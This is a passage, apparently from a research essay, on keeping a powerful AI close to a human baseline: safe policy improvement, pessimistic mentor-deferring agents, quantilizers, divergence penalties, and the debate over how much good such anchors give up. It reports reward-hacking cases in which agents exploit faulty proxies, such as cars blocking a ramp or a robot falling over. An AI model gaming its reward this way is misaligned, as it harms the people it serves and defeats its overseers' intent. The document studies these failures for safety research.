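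The benefit of bootstrapping depended on how good the baseline was. With a poor baseline and little data, bootstrapping was too cautious, and ordinary reinforcement learning did better on average performance and safety. With a very good baseline, only the bootstrapping methods remained safe in the worst 1% of runs. In a helicopter simulation, a standard neural network trained on the records did worse than the baseline, while a bootstrapped version did better.

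These experiments are stronger evidence of safety than the theorem, because the theorem requires so much data. One formula in the paper requires about eight million observations of every action in every square to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 on the small grid with 95% confidence, while the experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20 observations.

Later versions relax some of the requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the strict threshold with a limit that tightens as uncertainty grows, so the system can make small changes even where data are scarce. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers cases where people produced the data but nobody wrote down their policy. The system estimates the policy from the data, and the guarantee still applies to what the people actually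 did.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Petrik and colleagues assume that the true reward is known, and say that their method could easily be extended to estimate it. Laroche and colleagues estimate each action's average reward from the recorded rewards. Both methods therefore protect against mistakes about what an action leads to or how much reward usually follows. Goodhart damage, by contrast, occurs when the reward is measured accurately but is the wrong thing to measure.

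In the energy grid example from the opening section, suppose the records contain thousands of cases in which operators loosened a safety threshold and recorded outages fell. Baseline bootstrapping would then have enough data to allow looser thresholds everywhere. The data would be accurate about recorded outages but would provide little evidence about the growing risk of a catastrophic blackout, which the reward leaves out.

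More data can weaken the protection. While an action is rare in the records, the system must keep taking it at the human rate, so a rare action that the reward scores wrongly does no more harm than before. But if people take the action once in a thousand times and the threshold is 20, about 20,000 records of the same situation will usually be enough to lift this restriction. If the reward favours the action, the system may then take it every time, a thousand times as often as people do.

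### Requiring improvement under every candidate value

The robust comparison can be adapted to this problem by replacing the set of possible models with a set of possible value functions. A value function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is, and each candidate in the set is one view of what true value might be. For each available policy, the system calculates the improvement over human policy under every candidate and notes the smallest. It then chooses the policy whose smallest improvement is largest:

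choose π to maximize the minimum, over all candidates v, of v(π) − v(human policy).

Human policy scores zero under this rule, so the system never has to choose a policy with a negative score. If true value is one of the candidates, the chosen policy is at least as good as human policy by true value.

Suppose the builders can't agree whether true value consists mainly of reported satisfaction, health or freedom, and they make each view a candidate. The numbers below are invented.

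| Policy | Satisfaction view | Health view | Freedom view | Smallest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human policy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A | 9 | 7 | 4 | −1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 30 | −20 | 2 | −25 |

The rule picks B, the only change that all three views favour. A system that maximized the satisfaction view would pick C, which is a disaster on the health view. Averaging the three views would lead to A, which scores 6.67 against 5.83 for B but somewhat reduces freedom.

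The closest established work is on apprenticeship learning, in which a system watches an expert without being told the expert's reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) describes it as a game in which one player picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward under which that policy does worst relative to the expert. Syed and Schapire's *A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning* (2008) gave an algorithm that, with enough examples, finds a policy that is at least nearly as good as the expert's and may be substantially better.

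Subtracting the expert's score as a baseline can change which policies a rule accepts. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) maximizes the lowest reward across the set without this subtraction. Suppose human policy scores 2 on the health view and 50 on the freedom view, and a change would make these 3 and 40. The lowest score rises from 2 to 3, so a rule based on lowest scores accepts the change. The improvement rule rejects it because the score on the freedom view falls by 10.

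The choice of policy also depends on whether the system seeks the largest guaranteed improvement or only avoids an expected loss. Suppose it may choose at random among the policies in the table, and it maximizes the average gain on the satisfaction view, provided the average doesn't fall on either of the other two views. The best mixture is about 22% A, 73% B and 5% C, which gains 2.8 on the satisfaction view and breaks even on the others. This mixture includes a 5% chance of C because the gains from A and B offset C's expected loss. The rule that maximizes the smallest improvement chooses B with certainty, even when mixtures are allowed.

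#### How wide the set should be

The guarantee fails if true value isn't in the set. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) makes this point about apprenticeship learning, where designers usually assume that the true cost is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. According to *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025), the right class of costs can be hard to identify.

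The danger is greater for a superintelligence, because a powerful search can find faults that all the candidates share. If every candidate relies partly on what people say about their lives, a policy that alters people's brains could score well under all of them. The smallest improvement across the candidates is then another proxy. Adding candidates helps only if some of them measure something the others leave out.

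However, a wide enough set of value functions rules out every change. If one more candidate gave human policy 5 and the three alternatives 4 each, the system would have to keep human policy. The same thing happens if the set contains both a value function and its opposite, since any gain under one is an equal loss under the other. There is also always some value function that gives the highest score to whatever people already do. Builders who want any improvement have to exclude such functions, which means deciding that some of what people do is a mistake.

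The builders also have to put the candidates on a common scale. Suppose another policy, D, scores 5.6 on the satisfaction view and 9 on the other two. Its smallest improvement is 0.6, so it beats B. If the builders halve all the scores on the satisfaction view, D's smallest improvement becomes 0.3 while B's remains 0.5, so B wins again. Rescaling doesn't affect whether a policy improves on human policy under every candidate, but it can affect which of the improving policies wins.

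A quantilizer requires only a limit on the average hidden loss under the baseline, not a list of candidates. Builders who can write down a good set of candidates can get a stronger guarantee than a quantilizer provides, namely that nothing gets worse on average. Builders who have no idea what their measures leave out can't use this guarantee, but they may still have reason to think that people rarely exploit the omission.

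### Deferring to a human mentor

Baseline bootstrapping relies on seeing the same situation many times. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that situations in a complex environment rarely repeat exactly, and that a safe action may become unsafe when conditions change. They designed an idealized agent that keeps many models of the world, each with a probability based on everything the agent has observed, and that can ask a human mentor to act in its place.

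To choose an action, the agent takes its most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a set level β. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. Suppose it has four models with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first three, so it ignores a disaster that only the fourth predicts. With β = 0.98 or higher, it considers all four.

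The agent also estimates how well the mentor would do by randomly drawing a world model and a mentor model according to their probabilities. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case result by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent therefore learns from the mentor in situations that its pessimism would have led it to avoid.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an unprecedented kind of event. The designers don't have to list the events they fear if these fall within a class for which they have set up the agent's models. Pessimism works because no observation can refute a model in which an unprecedented event leads to ruin. An agent that still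 considers such a model has reason to avoid the event.

The theorem covers some of the cases that a faulty reward would miss. Nobody has ever altered the brains of a whole population to make people report satisfaction, so the agent would probably not start, even if its reward favoured the result. Slow losses of political freedom have happened many times, so the theorem doesn't protect against them. It also treats good and bad novelties alike, so the mentor would have to be the first to end a disease. In both results, performance is measured by the reward the agent observes, so doing as well as the mentor by that measure doesn't ensure doing as well by true value.

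Having the mentor act has an advantage over having the mentor supervise, because people may fail to recognize that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out themselves. A related design, the pessimistic imitator, copies the mentor with similar caution but does not pursue a reward.

The agent is a mathematical ideal. Cohen and Hutter accept that the general version is intractable and hope that approximations will preserve its properties. The right amount of pessimism is also uncertain. They cite earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Similarly, in Laroche and colleagues' grid experiment, a method that planned for the worst case stayed in the centre, where it had the most data, instead of heading for the goal.

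### Average gains and individual harm

A policy can be better than human policy on average and still leave many people worse off. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) illustrates this with four patients who can receive surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and reduces the rate of harm from a half to a quarter.

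Their method subtracts a penalty from each outcome in proportion to the estimated probability that the action leaves the patient worse off than a reference action would. An ordinary learning algorithm then maximizes the adjusted outcomes. They tested it on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with one fixed treatment as the reference.

| Policy | Average outcome | Rate of harm |
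|---|---|---|
| Historical treatment | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Highest outcome, no penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Penalty of 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Penalty of 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

Compared with the policy that ignored harm, the larger penalty reduced harm by about three quarters and lowered the average outcome by 16%. Both penalized policies did better than historical treatment on both measures, so in these data, caution about harm did not require staying close to what doctors had done.

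A human baseline would naturally use human policy as its reference instead of one fixed treatment. Li and colleagues define this version, policy-relative harm, as an extension, but their experiments don't test it. It compares the actions that the evaluated policy and the human policy would take in the same situation at the same time. A series of decisions could therefore pass each comparison and still lead people into situations that human policy would have avoided.

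The rate of harm also can't be observed directly, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without a treatment. Suppose 50% of untreated patients recover and 60% of treated patients do. These rates are consistent with the treatment helping 10% of patients and harming nobody, but also with it helping 50% and harming 40%. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume how strongly a patient's two possible outcomes are related, and they recommend repeating the analysis with different assumptions. On the HIV data, the penalized policies had less estimated harm than the alternatives under all three assumptions they tried.

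Over a century, the comparison becomes even harder because different policies would lead to different people being born, so many of those alive at the end would have no counterpart under human policy. Even among people alive today, a rule against harming anyone would forbid a vaccination campaign that saved a million lives and caused a few severe reactions. A penalty for harm would allow the campaign, but the builders would then have to decide how much benefit justifies each harm.

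## The case that a human baseline gives up too much good

Quantilizers and conservative policy improvement both default to human behavior when evidence is lacking. Critics reply that human behavior may be a poor default, because a system that stays close to it could avoid every new disaster and still miss nearly all the good that a superintelligence could do.

### The limit on good worlds

The quantilizer proof shows that a quantilizer makes any option at most 1/q times as likely as the human baseline does, whether the option is wonderful or terrible. If a wonderful century has a one-in-a-million chance under the baseline, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives it at most a one-in-10,000 chance, even if its proxy is perfect.

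The proof also limits the quantilizer's expected value. If true value is measured on a scale where no world is worth less than zero, this expected value is at most 1/q times the average value of a human-chosen world, because Q(w) ≤ P(w)/q for every world w. If that average is a millionth of the best world's value, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected value of at most a ten-thousandth of the best world's value.

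If the average is a tenth of the best value, however, the ceiling for q = 0.1 is the best value itself, and the result depends on how value is spread. A quantilizer with an accurate proxy always picks a perfect world if one in ten is perfect and the rest are worthless, but it gets only a tenth of the best value if every world is worth exactly that much. The anchor gives up a lot of value when most of the value lies in worlds much rarer than q, and a low average alone doesn't show that this is the case.

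Conservative policy improvement sets no fixed limit on how good the outcome can be, since enough evidence would permit any departure from the baseline. But the best worlds are probably very unlike anything in the records, so evidence about them would be the hardest to get.

### How much better the best futures could be

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that making good futures better deserves roughly as much priority as preventing extinction. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and that if it does, the future will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Perfecting the surviving futures would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. If the two figures were 99% and 1%, the ratio would be 9,801. The numbers are illustrative,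 though MacAskill says the first pair is close to his own view.

On the first pair, an anchor that eliminated all risk of catastrophe but left the quality of the future unchanged would do as much good as raising that quality from 10% to 12.5%. MacAskill defines a best feasible future as one at or above the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If human-chosen worlds had the same distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching such a future on each draw.

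Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, explains why surviving futures might fall so far short of their potential. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. A single mistake could still deprive this society of most of its possible value without making anyone there unhappy. Its members might own digital minds that deserve rights, keep their population far smaller than it should be, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural.

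Moorhouse and MacAskill model this by treating the value of a future as the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03 and a future at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48, because one low factor makes the whole product low. We can also use the model to calculate what a quantilizer would achieve if its proxy ranked these futures perfectly and the human baseline matched their distribution.

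| How the future is chosen | Average value | Share of the 99.9th-percentile value |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all futures | 0.03 | 7% |
| At random from the best tenth | 0.17 | 35% |
| At random from the best hundredth | 0.36 | 76% |

In this model the anchor gives up much less than the low average suggests. A serious objection to the anchor requires value to be more concentrated than the model assumes, and Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to think it is. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal civilization confined to the Milky Way achieves only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. They also expect the best uses of resources to produce far more value per unit than almost any others. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that if value is the product of hundreds of factors,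 an average future might have only about 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best future's value, a gap too large for any usable q to close.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most theories that put a ceiling on value don't avoid this problem. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity affects such a small part of the total that value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the ceiling applies only to humanity's contribution, and the theory counts goods and bads separately, a tiny share of suffering across a vast civilization can cancel most of the good. They identify one kind of theory that is easy to satisfy, which subtracts bads from goods before applying a low ceiling. But under that theory, a slight change in the balance of goods and bads can turn a vast future from worthless to near-perfect, which they consider implausible.

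How much good a human baseline gives up therefore depends heavily on moral theory. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 of the best feasible future on theories with a ceiling on value and 0.0001 on a theory without one. Someone unsure which theory is right faces a further difficulty, which they illustrate with two options. The safer option gives a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The riskier one gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

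Comparing the options requires putting the theories on a common scale. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is set to the same size for every theory, the safer option is much better. If the theories are scaled to have equal variance, the safer option is only slightly better. If they are compared two at a time, the riskier option is much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which method is right, but they think the fairest ones give more weight to theories without a ceiling when extinction is the worst possible result.

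*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes the product model for leaving out futures worse than nothing. These matter here because a quantilizer limits them as strictly as it limits wonderful ones. MacAskill himself roughly estimates that bads such as suffering deserve four to ten times the weight of goods such as happiness. On that estimate, giving up a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wonderful world is worthwhile if it removes a 1 in 4,000 chance of an equally extreme terrible one, or a 1 in 10,000 chance at the highest weight.

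A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren, and might be our own world with all the harm and pain removed. Moorhouse and MacAskill also distinguish hoping for an outcome from choosing it, since it may be wrong to take huge risks on other people's behalf even when doing so has a higher expected value.

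Near-best worlds may also be less rare under the human baseline than these arguments imply. As Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people design them. If people would eventually look for the best future and find it, a baseline that includes their efforts gives such futures a reasonable probability. The probability would be as low as one in a million only if people seldom looked for such a future or usually failed to find it.

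### Delay and permanent loss

Bostrom (2003) calculated in *Astronomical Waste* what humanity loses by settling other stars later. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars and that each could support about 10¹⁰ people. Every second of delay then means losing more than 10¹³ potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹.

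Bostrom concludes from these numbers that a delay is worth accepting if it makes catastrophe less likely, even though they seem to count against anything that slows a superintelligence down. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny part of the total, whereas a catastrophe can lose all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that estimate, an anchor that delayed settlement by a thousand years would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

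This calculation assumes that the goal is to maximize total wellbeing. Someone who cares mainly about people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, has more reason to want speed, because people alive today may die of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom thinks that someone with this view must weigh those deaths against the risk of a catastrophe.

Bostrom's argument also assumes that the delay ends. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that his phrase strictly means the cost of delay, although writers often use it for failed or flawed expansion. The difference matters for an anchor because Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and a permanent anchor that kept nearly all value out of reach would qualify.

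A permanent anchor might give up too much good by limiting civilization to what human minds can work out. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and working out how to use a galaxy well may require thinking that no group of people could complete. If so, even well-meaning people with plenty of time would miss most of the best options, and an amazing future would require superintelligence. This is uncertain, because a huge number of people who cooperated well and stayed free to try new kinds of society might slowly do much of the same work. The argument is also stronger against never building a superintelligence than against anchoring one, because an anchored superintelligence could still study the options and explain them while people made the decisions.

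### When the reference policy is weak

Present-day systems already show a version of this loss. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) compares systems anchored to a reference policy with systems that repair the proxy reward instead. It tests both on four simulated tasks with faulty proxies.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Result of maximizing it |
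|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns continue when few people are infected |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | The patient's health suffers |
| Directing self-driving cars | Rewards average speed | The cars block a ramp so that others can't join the highway |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts dry tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at the sprinkler | Some tomatoes never get water |

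In the first three tasks, the reference policy imitated real pandemic measures, expert treatment and human driving, respectively. In the fourth, it watered only some of the tomatoes.

The repair method trains a system on the current proxy and collects complete runs from that system and the reference policy. A judge picks the better run in each pair, and the method learns a correction to add to the proxy. The correction is meant to leave the proxy unchanged where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the correction mainly lowers the worse run's score instead of raising the better run's. The method then trains a new system on the corrected proxy and repeats the process.

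The repaired proxies produced policies that beat the reference policy on all four tasks. These policies also did better than a system that optimized the original proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the reference policies weren't good enough for any of the penalties they tried to work well. The repair method still matched or beat its rivals when the reference policy started out random. Comparison with a weak human policy can therefore help reveal faults in the proxy, even if keeping a system close to that policy works poorly.

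These results are limited evidence against anchoring in general. Each was an average over only three training runs, and the preferences came from a simulated judge that knew the true reward. The anchor was a penalty, not a quantilizer's limit on probability ratios. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that similar penalties can work for language models, which often start from a good reference policy. On the insulin task, longer training on the repaired proxy eventually made the results worse, so the repair had not removed every fault that a stronger optimizer could exploit.

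The method can also correct bad behaviour only after someone has observed it. In a simulator, a blocked highway ramp harms no one and provides useful data. But a superintelligence acting on a faulty proxy might do permanent damage on its first run, and no judge could observe two century-long outcomes in full and compare them.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* reaches a similar conclusion about a quantilizer that samples from a learned model of human behaviour. Such a system is probably almost as safe as a human but not much more powerful, and attempts to make it more powerful weaken the safety guarantee. Carey's mixed results are consistent with this.

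### Less restrained competitors

A builder who accepts a loss of performance may be overtaken by one who doesn't. MacAskill thinks the first wave of space settlement could permanently control almost all the resources humanity can ever reach, so the consequences could last a very long time.

Whether competition outweighs the case for an anchor depends on how dangerous the rival is. Suppose a builder's system has a 1% risk of causing a disaster with an anchor and a 30% risk without one, and that anchoring raises the chance that a rival's unanchored system decides the future from 20% to 60%. If the rival's system also has a 30% risk, anchoring reduces the total risk from 30% to about 18%. If the rival's system has a 60% risk, the total is about 36% with or without the anchor.

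Falling behind is therefore a good reason to abandon the human baseline only when rivals are considerably more dangerous than the builder would be without it. Even then, a rule requiring every builder to keep the baseline would be better, since it would reduce the risk to 1% in this example.

### Who decides which worlds are best

Judging some worlds to be vastly better than ordinary ones requires a measure of value, and a superintelligence would have to use a proxy to find those worlds. MacAskill himself says we should assume we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like. If so, we should put little trust in a proxy to identify one future in a million.

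Suppose a proxy gives its top score to every near-best world and to one other world in 10,000. If near-best worlds are one in a million, these false positives outnumber them by 100 to 1. A maximizer that picks at random among the top-scoring worlds gets a false positive 99% of the time and a near-best world the other 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets a false positive 1% of the time and a near-best world once in 10,000 draws, so anchoring to the baseline reduces both chances about a hundredfold.

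If the false worlds are ordinary, the maximizer loses nothing by trying. If they are worthless, the maximizer has the higher expected value only when a near-best world is worth more than about 100 ordinary ones. It is easily worth that much on theories where value grows in proportion to resources, so in this example those theories imply that a 99% chance of losing everything is worth accepting. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt the theories, or to doubt that a choice this important should depend on expected value alone.

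Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that uncertainty alone about whether a few uses of resources are hugely valuable makes the expected distribution of value heavy-tailed. But uncertainty about the proxy also makes the expected distribution of its errors heavy-tailed. The builders can't infer which tail is heavier from their uncertainty about the best futures, so they can't tell whether optimization will help.

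People may also disagree about which world is best. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument that human value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argues that removing one ingredient of human value could ruin the future. Without boredom, for example, a civilization might repeat a single perfect experience forever. If he is right, extreme optimization by a system with slightly wrong values could leave nothing worthwhile.

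Carlsmith observes that this argument also applies to differences between humans. Some of his friends would accept the repeated perfect experience, so their ideal future might be nearly worthless to Yudkowsky. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree on many things with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But taken to extremes, the first view favours a universe full of bliss and the second an empty one. Two complete egoists disagree even more simply, because each wants everything for himself.

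Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people's values are this far apart. He thinks many humans would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips. He also allows that people's values might converge if they reflected for long enough, but he points out that this is an empirical hypothesis that needs a defence.

His observation supports the anchor if people agree about ordinary worlds more than they agree about extreme ones. Suppose each of ten groups values its own ideal world at 1, the other groups' ideals at 0, and an ordinary human-chosen world at 0.3. If a lottery decides which group directs an unanchored superintelligence, each group's expected value is 0.1, so all ten prefer an ordinary world. But if each group values an ordinary world at only 0.05, all ten prefer the lottery. If people's values are so fragile that other people's ideals are worthless to them, ordinary worlds may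 be nearly worthless to them too.

### A first step that people can revise

Many of these losses are small if people can later loosen or remove the anchor. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes without knowing in advance what they are. He expects it to have a low risk of catastrophe and to leave room for many moral views. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* suggests that such a society would keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, organize debate so that better arguments win, and be stable enough to protect these arrangements.

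A quantilizer has a much better chance of reaching such a society than of reaching a near-best world directly. Many countries already have elections, courts and open debate, so good versions of them could be reasonably probable under the human baseline. If one in ten human-chosen worlds kept its options open, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and an accurate proxy could choose such a world every time. An anchored system could also help researchers find a better proxy, which is close to the temporary role Gillen had in mind for his assistant.

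Human-chosen worlds don't always let people revise their choices later, however. If 5% of them end in a permanent dictatorship that scores well on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could choose such a world half the time. Early claims to space could also become permanent under a well-meaning government. The builders would need a proxy that measures whether people can still change course, and that measure could also be flawed.

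If people can't revise the first step, we can't defend the anchor by saying they'll make better choices later. Bostrom's reason for accepting delay also fails because the loss is permanent, and builders can't repair the proxy after seeing what it did. Doubt about the proxy is still a good reply, because a maximizer's mistake would also be permanent. Carlsmith's observation still counts against giving one person or group permanent control, as long as most people find ordinary human worlds reasonably good. But neither reply makes a permanent anchor good in itself, and on theories that give ordinary worlds almost no value, even a small chance of a near-best future could outweigh both.

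## Whether hidden losses stay bounded when the proxy is badly wrong

Taylor's proof that a quantilizer limits expected harm assumes that an option can be worse than its proxy score but never better. Human-chosen worlds probably break this assumption. A proxy based on reported satisfaction could understate the value of a century in which people report little satisfaction while their scientists do the work that later ends most diseases. It could also overstate the value of a century if people were very satisfied while slowly losing their political freedom.

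### When the proxy misses gains as well as losses

Carey compared the guarantees of quantilizing, maximizing and imitating under different assumptions about what a proxy can miss. In each case, the builders know only that hidden losses exceed hidden gains by at most k on average under the human baseline.

| What the proxy may miss | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Losses of any size, gains up to a fixed limit | Quantilizing |
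| Losses up to a fixed limit, gains of any size | Maximizing or imitating |
| Losses and gains of any size | Imitating |

Even small hidden gains weaken a quantilizer's guarantee, because they can offset large losses in the average. If no option is better than its score by more than g, the guarantee falls by g(1 − q)/q. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and k = 0.05, the best q was about 0.105 and the guarantee was 1.26. With g = 0.1, the best q rises to about 0.25 and the guarantee falls to 0.77.

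If losses have a limit but gains don't, quantilizing is never the best choice. Every option in the quantilizer's top fraction could carry the largest possible loss, while large enough gains among the discarded options keep the baseline average acceptable. A maximizer risks the same loss and gets a higher score. Suppose the best option scores 4, the top tenth averages 1.75 and the whole baseline averages 0, again with k = 0.05. If no loss can exceed 1, maximizing guarantees 3, quantilizing with q = 0.1 guarantees 0.75, and imitating guarantees −0.05. If losses can reach 5, the guarantees are −1, −3.25 and −0.05, so imitating is best.

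When hidden gains and losses can both be of any size, only exact imitation guarantees a bound on the expected loss. Suppose half of all human-chosen worlds are 1,000 points better than they look and the other half are 1,000 points worse. The average hidden loss k is zero, so by the formula k/q, quantilizing would be safe at any q. But if the worse half has the higher proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks a world from that half and loses 1,000 points. Even q = 0.99, which discards only the lowest-scoring 1% of worlds, gives an expected loss of about 10 points, and this loss grows in proportion to the size of the hidden effects.

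Any other rule that departs from the baseline has the same problem, because it must choose some option more often than people do and another less often. The proxy may omit a vast loss from the first option and a vast gain from the second, and these can cancel exactly under the baseline but not under the new rule. An imitator with small errors also departs from the baseline, so it loses the guarantee.

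Builders can restore the quantilizer's guarantee by ignoring gains and limiting the average of the losses alone. Suppose 2% of human-chosen worlds hide a disaster, counted as a loss of 1 point, and another 2% hide a gain of 1 point. The losses and gains average to zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could have a 20% chance of disaster and no chance of the gain. Setting k to 0.02, the average of the losses alone, gives the correct limit of 0.2 on the expected loss.

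This figure is harder to know than the net figure. Carey expected a small k on the grounds that people's conduct makes up for what their instructions leave out. But a record of tolerable results shows only that losses didn't greatly outweigh gains, not that losses were rare.

Builders of a quantilizer over whole worlds should assume that the proxy can miss large gains as well as large losses. A single decision can have effects for as long as civilization lasts, with no obvious limit on how good or bad they are. Putting true value on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't help much, because hidden gains could still be as large as 1. For q = 0.1, the formula's upper bound on expected loss would then be at least 9, although no loss on that scale can exceed 1. The builders therefore need a separate estimate of how often human-chosen worlds go badly wrong in ways that the proxy misses.

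Narrow tasks can fit the original assumption much better. In Carey's pinball experiment, the proxy was the game score, and the true score subtracted a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, so the proxy could overstate performance but never understate it. His other two tasks had no such limit. The car's proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, while its true score depended on how soon it finished. The hopping robot's proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, while its true score depended on staying up and moving ahead. Systems that maximized these proxies left the car sitting on the right-hand hill, made the robot fall over, and trapped the pinball indefinitely.

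Pinball was therefore the only task with a guarantee, but quantilizing substantially beat imitation only in the robot task. Carey had 3,835 recordings of people controlling the robot, 901 for the car and 380 for pinball. In pinball, a smaller q didn't reliably raise even the proxy score, which suggests that the networks failed to reproduce the better games they were trained to copy.

Carey also mentions an earlier paper by Everitt and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which analyzes quantilizing over many steps in ergodic problems, where the system can always return to situations it has left. Such problems exclude permanent disasters, which are the main concern when a superintelligence chooses among whole worlds.

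### Four measures of distance from the baseline

A quantilizer limits the largest probability ratio, while most working systems limit an average of some kind. The Rényi divergences form a family that connects these measures. For a system that chooses option w with probability Q(w), where the baseline probability is P(w), the divergence of order α is

1/(α − 1) × log of the sum over w of Q(w)^α × P(w)^(1 − α).

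A higher order α gives more weight to options that the system has made much more likely. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes KL divergence. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of the average probability ratio over the system's own choices, and that average equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. As α grows without limit, the formula becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio.

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a system that maximizes its score minus a penalty on its Rényi divergence from the baseline. With infinite order, the system is a quantilizer. With order 1, it multiplies each option's baseline probability by an exponential function of the option's score. With an order near 0, it is almost a pure maximizer, because it can avoid nearly all of the penalty by following the baseline a tiny fraction of the time.

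The table below compares four ways of choosing. The KL penalty in the third row is set to give the same average score as the quantilizer when scores follow a normal distribution.

| Rule | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 9 | 10 |
| Best of ten samples | 1.40 | 4.3 | 10 |
| KL penalty, same average score | 1.54 | 21 | No limit |
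| Baseline 99% of the time, a one-in-a-billion option 1% of the time | 0.15 | 100,000 | 10 million |

The rule in the last row stays closest to the baseline as measured by KL divergence. It makes one option ten million times as likely, but KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, which is only about 16, and the system chooses that option only 1% of the time. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so the same rule scores 100,000.

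Chi-squared divergence also gives a limit on harm when the proxy misses both gains and losses. A system's expected hidden loss can exceed the baseline's by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence times the standard deviation of the hidden losses, with gains counted as negative losses. In the example of worlds that are 1,000 points better or worse than they look, the standard deviation is 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a chi-squared divergence of 1, so the limit is 1,000 points, which is the most it can actually lose.

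Limiting the largest ratio of the system's probabilities to the human baseline's protects better against rare disasters than limiting the chi-squared divergence. Suppose one in a million human-chosen worlds contains a hidden disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99 and at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a world. Another system with the same divergence could choose one about 1% of the time, a hundred times as often.

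Strict limits also prevent useful departures from the human baseline. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a hypothetical human and AI that can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but by different methods. If the AI's imitation of the human method rarely produces a solution, a quantilizer based on that imitation will rarely solve a puzzle unless q is very small. With a looser penalty, the AI can use its own method, but its solutions may be far from anything the human would have produced.

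### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail completely when extreme errors aren't rare enough. They treat the proxy as true value plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. This is true of power laws but not of the normal distribution.

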